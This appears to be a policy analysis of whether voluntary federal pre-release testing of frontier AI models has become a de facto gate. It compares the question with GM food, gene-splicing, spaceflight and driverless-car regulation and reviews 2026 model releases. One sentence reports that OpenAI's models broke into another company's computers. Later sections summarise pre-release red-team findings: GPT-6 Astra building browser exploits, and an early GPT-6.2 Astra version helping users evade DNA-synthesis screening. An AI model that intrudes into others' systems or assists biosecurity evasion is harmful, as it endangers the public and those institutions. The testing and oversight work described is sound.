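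Customers give companies another reason to seek review. GAO found that the FDA's letter generally helps companies market their products. Grain from many farms gets mixed together, so food companies and exporters have good reason to avoid a crop that could make a whole shipment unsaleable. Syngenta sold a modified corn that American regulators had cleared but China had not. China began rejecting shipments in 2013, American farmers sued over their lost sales, and Syngenta agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. The missing approval was China's, not the FDA's, but a seed company considering skipping a review has to consider the same kind of loss.

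Consultation on modified food therefore probably works as a gate in practice. No law penalizes a company for skipping it, but one that did would risk weakening its legal position and losing customers. The evidence would be stronger if a large developer had openly refused to consult and suffered for it.

The FDA's voluntary consultation process is better at getting companies to take part than at getting them to hand over data. CSPI's *Plugging the holes in biotech food safety* examined 14 submissions and found that companies sometimes refused the FDA's requests for more information. Monsanto, Ciba-Geigy and Dow AgroSciences each declined to provide data on insect-resistant corn. GAO reviewed five submissions and found that the FDA had been able to get the extra data it wanted. The two findings could both be right, since GAO's sample was small. Because the FDA can't compel companies to answer,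 it depends on how much they value the letter that closes a consultation. CAISI is in much the same position with AI developers.

### The notice that never became compulsory

In January 2001 the FDA proposed a rule that would have legally required developers to submit their data at least 120 days before selling a modified food. The agency had received more than 35,000 written comments after three public meetings, and many people wanted something firmer than a voluntary system. It also expected future crops to be harder to assess than those in the first 45 consultations, which had covered only nine general kinds of modification, such as resistance to insects or weedkillers. The FDA did not propose to require approval for every modified food, because it thought many modifications would leave a food's legal status unchanged.

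The proposal appeared two days before President George W. Bush took office, and the FDA never finished it. By July 2008 officials said the rule might no longer be needed because voluntary consultation was working well, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops*, but representatives of the food and rice industries told GAO that safety assessments should be mandatory. Near-universal participation had apparently persuaded the FDA that it did not need the rule, much as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's account of self-regulation would predict.

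Modified food also never had a disaster like the one that led to the 1938 drug law. GAO reported that accidental releases of modified crops had apparently made nobody ill, although several had caused financial losses. In 2006, traces of an unapproved Bayer rice turned up in the American supply, and Bayer later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. The law Congress passed in 2016 was about labels, and it replaced Vermont's new labeling requirement with a national disclosure standard that many campaigners thought weaker.

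In 2024 guidance, the FDA added a lighter option for developers who edit a plant's own genes. They can ask for a voluntary meeting instead of a full consultation, unless the food has characteristics that may raise safety questions. The review is still voluntary after three decades of high participation.

### Gene-splicing research

Scientists were the first to ask for limits on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The group agreed to put off certain experiments and to do others only with precautions.

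The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The most dangerous permitted experiments needed the most secure laboratories, and scientists had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. Some experiments also needed approval before they began. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, so the guidelines were binding for NIH-funded researchers. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals.

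The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Gerald Ford to close that gap. A federal committee then examined whether officials could rely on existing statutes, such as the Toxic Substances Control Act, and concluded in March 1977 that they needed a new law. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department used an existing export statute against Anthropic instead of waiting for Congress.

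In 1977, the Environmental Law Reporter described a near-consensus that federal legislation would eventually control the research, with its breadth and strictness still open questions. Time's *DOOMSDAY*, published the same year, referred to "impending federal legislation" that would also cover industry laboratories.

None of the bills passed. Their supporters disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, as supporters of AI legislation do now. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the weakened bacteria were unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy, who had proposed a national commission to regulate the research, withdrew support for his own bill in September 1977. There was also no accident to keep Congress interested. By 1982 many people believed early estimates had exaggerated the risk, and NIH had relaxed its guidelines several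 times, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

Cambridge, Massachusetts, set its own rules without waiting for Congress. At the city council's request, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspended some of their riskier work while a board of residents studied it. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and it applied them to everyone in the city, including companies.

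Elsewhere, companies could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines. NIH created a procedure for them to submit their plans voluntarily, and Genentech and Eli Lilly used it for large-scale work. Companies had reasons to cooperate besides caution, since one that ignored the guidelines would have looked careless after an accident and might have provoked another city into passing an ordinance. Companies also needed FDA approval to sell drugs made by modified bacteria, such as the insulin that Lilly brought to market in 1982. But nobody inspected private laboratories for compliance, so it is hard to know how much work companies left unreported.

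The episode suggests that an AI law is not inevitable. In the spring of 1977, a well-informed observer could reasonably have predicted a federal statute, but none passed. The episode also supports keeping some rules flexible. NIH could relax its guidelines as the evidence improved, while a commission set up by Congress might have kept strict rules for much longer. But the evidence on AI in 2026 has been less reassuring, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, whereas the escaped bacterium of the 1970s remained hypothetical.

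### Commercial spaceflight

Federal law requires a company to get a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before a commercial rocket launch, but the requirement is there to protect people on the ground. Among other things, the company has to show that the expected number of public casualties is no more than one per 10,000 launches.

The people on board have much less protection. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 barred the FAA from making most rules for their safety for eight years. The agency could still restrict a design or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on a licensed flight, or had come dangerously close to doing so. Supporters of the act argued that regulators could not yet write sensible rules for vehicles that barely existed, and that early rules might lock in the wrong design. Congress has repeatedly extended the ban, most recently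 in 2024, when it moved the end date to 1 January 2028, 23 years after the act became law.

Passengers give informed consent instead. Before they sign a consent form, the company must tell them in writing about the known hazards, the vehicle's safety record and the fact that the government has not certified it as safe for carrying people. The FAA has published non-binding recommended practices, and ASTM International, the organisation behind the toy standard, set up a committee in 2016 to write voluntary standards for the industry.

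In October 2014, SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane built to carry tourists for Virgin Galactic, broke apart over California during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. Investigators found that the plane's builder had failed to protect against a single mistake by the crew. Congress still extended the bar about a year later, probably in part because the person killed was a test pilot, which made the accident seem more like a risk of the profession than a danger to customers.

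NASA, however, required more than a consent form when it hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. Both companies had to meet detailed safety requirements and win NASA's certification. In 2024 NASA sent Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty because it did not trust the thrusters, and the two astronauts who had arrived in it waited for a SpaceX capsule. Private passengers on SpaceX's Dragon have also benefited, because they fly in a type of capsule that NASA certified for its own crews. No comparable customer checks the vehicles used for short tourist flights.

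Informed consent makes sense when the person accepting a risk is the one who would be harmed. It does not fit the most serious dangers from frontier models. A hospital patient whose records disappear in an AI-assisted cyberattack has not consented to that risk and may never have used the model. That patient is more like someone living under a rocket's flight path, whom federal law protects by requiring a launch licence.

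### Driverless cars

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal official approves an ordinary new model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterward. In 2016 NHTSA suggested that approval before sale might suit automated cars, but that would have required a new law. In its 2017 guidance, it asked companies only to publish voluntary safety self-assessments and said they did not have to delay testing or deployment to do so.

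In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have made safety assessments for driverless cars compulsory and limited what states could require. The Senate version stalled, partly because some senators thought it too weak on safety. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported on the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car had hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The board counted only 16 voluntary self-assessments, although dozens of companies were testing cars. It recommended making the assessments compulsory, but NHTSA did not do so.

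In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, using its existing power to investigate defects. The reports give officials useful evidence, but only after a car is on the road.

In 2026 the federal government was still working to ease some rules for driverless cars and add others. In June the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars as part of an effort to ease regulation (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). A month later the administration was developing new safety requirements for how such cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

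### California's permits

The strictest approval requirements for driverless cars are California's state rules. A company needs one permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them to the public. The DMV can refuse, restrict or take away a permit.

The California DMV used that power against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, as the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state. It did so without going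 to court, by adding a restriction to the permits Waymo already held.

The ban followed earlier attempts to fix the problem. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones in May, and the DMV had already imposed restrictions and seen corrective actions before the new incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). To return to freeways, Waymo must now give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). The DMV limited the ban to freeways, so Waymo's cars can still use ordinary streets.

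The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had been using them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It would also have had trouble explaining any crash in Phoenix a week after California had found the same behaviour dangerous. One large state's gatekeeping can therefore affect the whole country, even though other states are free to let the cars drive.

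In an earlier case, in October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the car's safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

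A company can sometimes avoid a state's approval requirement by leaving the state. In December 2016 Uber began testing automated cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it needed none because a person was at the wheel. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which welcomed them. The fatal crash in Tempe happened 15 months later. California's rule worked within its borders, but it also moved some of the risk to a state with weaker rules. Leaving is less attractive to a company with a large business in the state, as Waymo has in California.

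A state could try the same thing with AI by requiring a permit before a developer offers a frontier model to its residents. The frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require one. A permit for a model would be harder to defend in court than one for a car, because states have long decided who may drive on their roads, whereas a model reaches customers everywhere over the internet. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring such permits to address catastrophic risks.

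### How the four cases compare

| Case | Participation | Visible harm | Number of firms | Who could refuse the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified food | Nearly every developer consults | No known illness from accidental releases by 2008, but large financial losses | A few big seed companies and some smaller ones | Food companies, grain traders and foreign governments |
| Gene-splicing research | Compulsory with NIH funding, and some companies joined voluntarily | No known outbreak | Few companies in the 1970s, but many university laboratories | NIH as funder, and a few cities |
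| Spaceflight | Consent forms are compulsory, and standards are optional | A test pilot's death in 2014 | A handful | NASA, for its own astronauts |
| Driverless cars | 16 self-assessments by November 2019 | A pedestrian's death in 2018 and a serious injury in 2023 | Dozens at first, later far fewer | California and other states with permit rules |

Voluntary review worked best for genetically modified food, where there were few developers and their customers could refuse the product. It worked worst for driverless cars, where companies gained little by publishing a self-assessment and lost nothing by not publishing one. Four cases are too few to tell whether the number of firms or the power of buyers mattered more. But spaceflight also has few firms, and its safety standards became compulsory in practice only for those that wanted NASA's business, which suggests that a demanding buyer matters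 a good deal.

Congress did not create a gate for spacecraft or cars after single deaths, whereas the drug and grid laws followed much greater harm. The scale of harm may matter, and so may how easily people can imagine themselves as the next victim. But these four cases are as selective a sample as the electricity, toy and drug cases, so they cannot show how often a serious accident leads to a law.

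### The closest match to frontier AI

Genetically modified food is the closest parallel to frontier AI. In both industries, a few large companies develop most of the products, and most of these companies voluntarily submit new products to a federal agency for review before release. The developer still decides when to launch. If AI followed the same path, CAISI's testing would become routine, no large developer would skip it, and Congress would see little reason to make it compulsory.

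There is reason to doubt that AI testing will follow the same course. The FDA could already seize unsafe food, and the law required approval for new additives, so a seed company that skipped the consultation took a clear legal risk. An AI developer that skips CAISI faces no comparable rule, though it may fear another letter from the Commerce Department.

The FDA's reviewers also had the easier task of judging whether a modified soybean was as safe as an ordinary one, which people had eaten for generations. GAO's experts mostly thought the available tests were good enough for that. A new frontier model has no counterpart with a long safety record. Testers can compare it with the previous model, but that model may be only a few months old, and the new one is being reviewed because it can do more.

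Timing differs too. Seed companies could accept a review lasting 18 months or more because a new crop takes years to develop and may sell for many more. An AI developer that waited 18 months would launch an obsolete model. Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days at most.

Finally, AI buyers are less demanding than grain traders, who will refuse a crop that could cause China to reject a shipment. Millions of people subscribe to chatbots without asking who tested them. Large companies and governments could put similar pressure on AI developers by insisting on outside review, but none seems to have done so yet.

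## Signs that voluntary review has become a gate

Seed companies treat the FDA's voluntary consultation as compulsory, and outsiders can tell partly because the agency keeps a public record of who took part. Federal review of AI models has no such record, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. A sign is informative if it is much more likely to appear when review has become a gate than when it has not. Another White House safety pledge would be weak evidence, because companies would probably make one either way.

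Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a practical gate has formed. Those are odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When a sign appears, the observer can update the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with a gate ÷ chance of the sign without one)

Suppose the big developers have a 90% chance of signing another pledge within a year if voluntary review has become a gate, and an 80% chance if it hasn't. A new pledge would then raise the probability that it has from 20% to about 22%.

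Now suppose officials ask a company to hold back a model it is ready to launch, and the company reluctantly agrees. If the chance of seeing this within a year is 40% with a gate and 4% without one, the odds of a gate rise to 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

Even with a gate, the chance of a public dispute is only 40%, because once a gate is well established, companies allow time for the review and fix problems quietly. A year without a dispute would therefore lower the observer's estimated probability of a gate only to about 14%.

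The company's reluctance matters because developers also delay models for their own reasons, as OpenAI did on 28 September when it halted a rollout over safety concerns. If every delay counted, this sign would appear almost as often whether or not review had become a gate.

The same evidence is also easy to count twice. OpenAI probably agreed to the limited launch of GPT-5.6 partly because of the June ban on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, so the two events together are much weaker evidence of a gate than two independent signs would be. Someone who treated them as independent, each ten times more likely if review has become a gate, would raise the probability of a gate from 20% to 96%, which is too high.

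Axios reported that the GPT-5.6 request was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The request came during a crisis and before the federal framework existed, so later releases are a better test of whether companies now have to expect such requests.

### Releases since August 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was an obvious candidate for federal review. It was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a web browser and turn them into a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking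 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The government's threshold for review is secret, but Astra very likely meets it.

Officials reviewed the model. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the voluntary review a "productive process" at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick interviewed him on 2 September. The compliment is weak evidence of how the review went, because Lutnick had banned a competitor's models in June and Altman had good reason to be polite to him.

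The length of the review is undisclosed. If officials had used the full 30 days before the 3 September launch, they would have started on 4 August, the day they went over the finished framework with companies. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not announced when companies would begin using the framework. The review may have been shorter than 30 days, or it may have begun under OpenAI's older agreement with CAISI.

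Astra came out late, but OpenAI described the delay as its own decision. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company had announced in August that it was slowing the release to add safeguards. A spokesperson said the delay was "a certain number of weeks" and followed the pause after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The system card says that OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for launch, on the advice of an internal safety group.

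OpenAI openly said in June that the government was behind the restrictions on GPT-5.6, so it would probably have been willing to say so again if officials had demanded this delay, even though a company might prefer to take the credit itself.

OpenAI also limited what the public could do with Astra. The ordinary version completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved building a demonstration attack, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work. This was a cost to the company, since Forlini describes defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of its revenue. The US government was among the first testers with full access to these abilities, but the access was for defending critical systems and didn't necessarily give officials any say over the launch.

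OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model was going to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying subscribers "over the coming days". GPT-5.6, which was below OpenAI's critical threshold, had taken 13 days to go from partners to the public after officials slowed its release. OpenAI therefore planned a fast rollout for the new model even though it was above that threshold, which is some evidence that the gate is not getting stricter.

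Another explanation is that Astra was better prepared. Four private organisations tried to defeat its safeguards before launch, and none found a weakness serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Officials may have been ready to object but found no reason to. When a well-prepared model passes easily, outsiders can't easily tell whether there was a gate.

The outside review with the clearest dates is a private one, of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's biology filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA-synthesis screening, the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. Earlier models had refused all such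 requests.

On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access. Versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer of protection.

An outside review therefore changed a model before its release, but this is weak evidence that review has become a gate. SecureBio had no power to stop the launch, and a company that only wanted useful feedback would have made the same fix. The case is better evidence that a review of one narrow danger can be useful in less than 30 days.

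Britain has published more than the United States about how dangerous these models are. On 1 December, its government-run AI Security Institute released results for both Astra models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved it with their cyber safeguards disabled. CAISI does not seem to have published anything comparable about either model. The British results came out after both models were released, so they are not evidence that any government controlled the launches.

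Anthropic's releases are harder to assess because it is unclear whether US officials saw the models before release or asked for any changes. After the June ban, Anthropic promised the US government early access to some of its most advanced models. If it kept that promise, officials probably saw Claude Fable 5.2 before its release on 9 November, and perhaps Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The June dispute may have had a more lasting effect on how companies describe weaknesses. Afterward, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks. A later Anthropic system card reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. If officials adopted such a standard, companies would have a better idea of which weaknesses might lead to another ban.

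Even less public information is available about Google's Gemini 4 and xAI's Grok 4.8. Both companies had testing agreements with CAISI by May, but the agreements don't show whether officials tested a particular model. The government says little about the models it does review, so the lack of public information is not evidence that review was skipped.

| Model | Federal testing before release | Length | Known change | What is undisclosed |
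|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Unclear | Unclear | None known from federal review | Whether officials had early access |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Yes, by Altman's account | Undisclosed | Weeks of delay and limits on hacking tasks, which OpenAI presented as its own decisions | Dates, tests and findings |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Unclear, though Anthropic had promised early access to some models | Unclear | None known from federal review | Whether the promise applied and what officials found |
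| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | Unclear | 22 days from SecureBio's first access to release | Stronger refusals after SecureBio's preliminary findings | Whether there was a federal review as well |
| Gemini 4 | Unclear | Unclear | None known from federal review | Whether officials had early access |
| Grok 4.8 | Unclear | Unclear | None known from federal review | Whether xAI takes part in the framework |

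None of these cases is publicly known to have repeated what happened to GPT-5.6. That should only somewhat lower an observer's estimate of the chance that voluntary review has become a gate, because the public might not hear about a quiet request to wait another week.

### Eight signs to watch

| Sign | What would count | Reading on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold or timetable | Officials publish which models need review and how long a developer should wait before launching | No. The order caps government access at 30 days, but the threshold and framework are secret |
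| Delayed or altered release | A company changes a launch it was ready for because officials asked | Yes for GPT-5.6 in June, with no clear case since August |
| Penalty for skipping review | A company declines review and loses a licence, a contract or access to a market as a result | No clear case |
| Contract or insurance terms | A large customer or insurer requires outside review before a model's release | None known for frontier models |
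| Dedicated funds and staff | Congress or an agency pays for a permanent team large enough to review every major release | None announced. The order relies on existing funds |
| Court ruling on the export-control power | A judge decides whether Commerce can restrict access to a hosted model | None. The only known case on the June ban ended without a ruling |
| State enforcement case | A state penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework | None known under the frontier-AI laws. California's suit against OpenAI uses older laws |
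| Enacted stop power | Congress lets officials block or withdraw a dangerous model | No. The bills have not passed |

A published threshold would be only moderate evidence of a gate, because an agency can publish clear rules for a scheme that remains voluntary. It would mainly help outsiders interpret the other signs. While the threshold is secret, they can't tell whether a developer that launches without federal review defied the government or had a model below the threshold.

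The government had helped test Fable 5 before launch, so the June ban punished a company for a dispute over a released model, not for skipping review. The ban therefore does not undermine the cautious reading on penalties.

A budget for several dozen permanent testers would be a more reliable sign than another announcement. The government can borrow a few experts from other work to handle an occasional crisis, but it can't review every major release that way. Such a budget would suggest that officials expected a steady flow of models, but it wouldn't show that companies had to submit them. It would be most informative alongside a contract term requiring submission or a launch that the government refused to allow.

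A ruling on the export-control power could be evidence for or against voluntary review having become a gate. Developers would have more reason to accept the next informal request if a court upheld the June letter, and less if a court struck it down.

A state enforcement case would show that safety frameworks had become binding, but not that review had become a gate. A judge's order to withdraw a model until the developer completed the tests it had promised would be much stronger evidence of a gate. The first cases under the New York and Illinois laws cannot come before 1 January 2027.

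If a law gave officials the power to stop a release, observers would need to watch the next few releases to see its effect. The power would have created a practical gate if developers began clearing launches with officials even though the law didn't require it. If developers launched as before and officials never used the power, the law would have made little difference.

### Signs that point the other way

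The clearest evidence against a gate would be a leading developer that openly refused federal review of a covered model, released it and faced no consequences. If that had a 5% chance of happening within a year with a gate and a 30% chance without one, the observer who started with a 20% estimate that a gate exists would drop to 4% after seeing it. Outsiders would need to wait several months after the release before counting it as evidence, because a customer or an official might take that long to respond.

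No such refusal was publicly known by 6 December. xAI is the most obvious company to watch because it is missing from the AI Now Institute's list of participants. A public refusal by any developer would be more informative than absence from that list, and most informative if the developer does a lot of business with the government.

The framework could also lapse. The Super Intelligence Force, whose deadline is in mid-February 2027, might replace it or let it fall out of use. A stricter replacement would not count as a lapse. The 2024 testing agreements outlived the executive order behind them, so testing could also continue after the framework ends. The sign of a lapse would be companies releasing highly capable models without federal testing and officials not trying to restore it. Outsiders had no clear evidence of this by 6 December, though the secrecy would make a quiet lapse hard to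 detect.

If Congress overrode the California, New York and Illinois laws with a voluntary standard, developers would lose their main legal duty to follow their own frameworks. No such law had passed by 6 December. The FRONTIER Act would be a mixed sign, because it would override parts of those laws but add federal audits and a stop power. A short preemption clause attached to a spending or defence bill would be a much clearer move away from binding rules, especially if it came without safety duties.

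### What a good forecast would ask

No widely cited prediction market or forecast from 2026 on mandatory pre-release review seems to be worded precisely enough to be useful here, and the wording matters a great deal. For example, forecasters could be asked whether the United States will require government review of frontier models before release by the end of 2027. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would probably count as a yes if it became law, even though a developer might still be free to launch after a bad result. The FRONTIER Act probably would not count, even though it would let officials ban a model. Another informal request like the one to OpenAI would not count either, but it might delay a release more than either law.

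Two narrower questions would separate the legal gate from the practical one:

- Will a federal law in force on 31 December 2027 prohibit the release of any class of general-purpose AI models until an official approves it or a waiting period ends?
- During 2027, will at least two developers publicly state that they delayed a frontier model by a week or more because US officials asked them to?

The first question would be easy to answer by reading the law. The answer to the second would not account for delays that companies kept secret, so a "no" would be less conclusive than a "yes". Requiring two developers would prevent a single dispute, like the one in June 2026, from being enough for a "yes".
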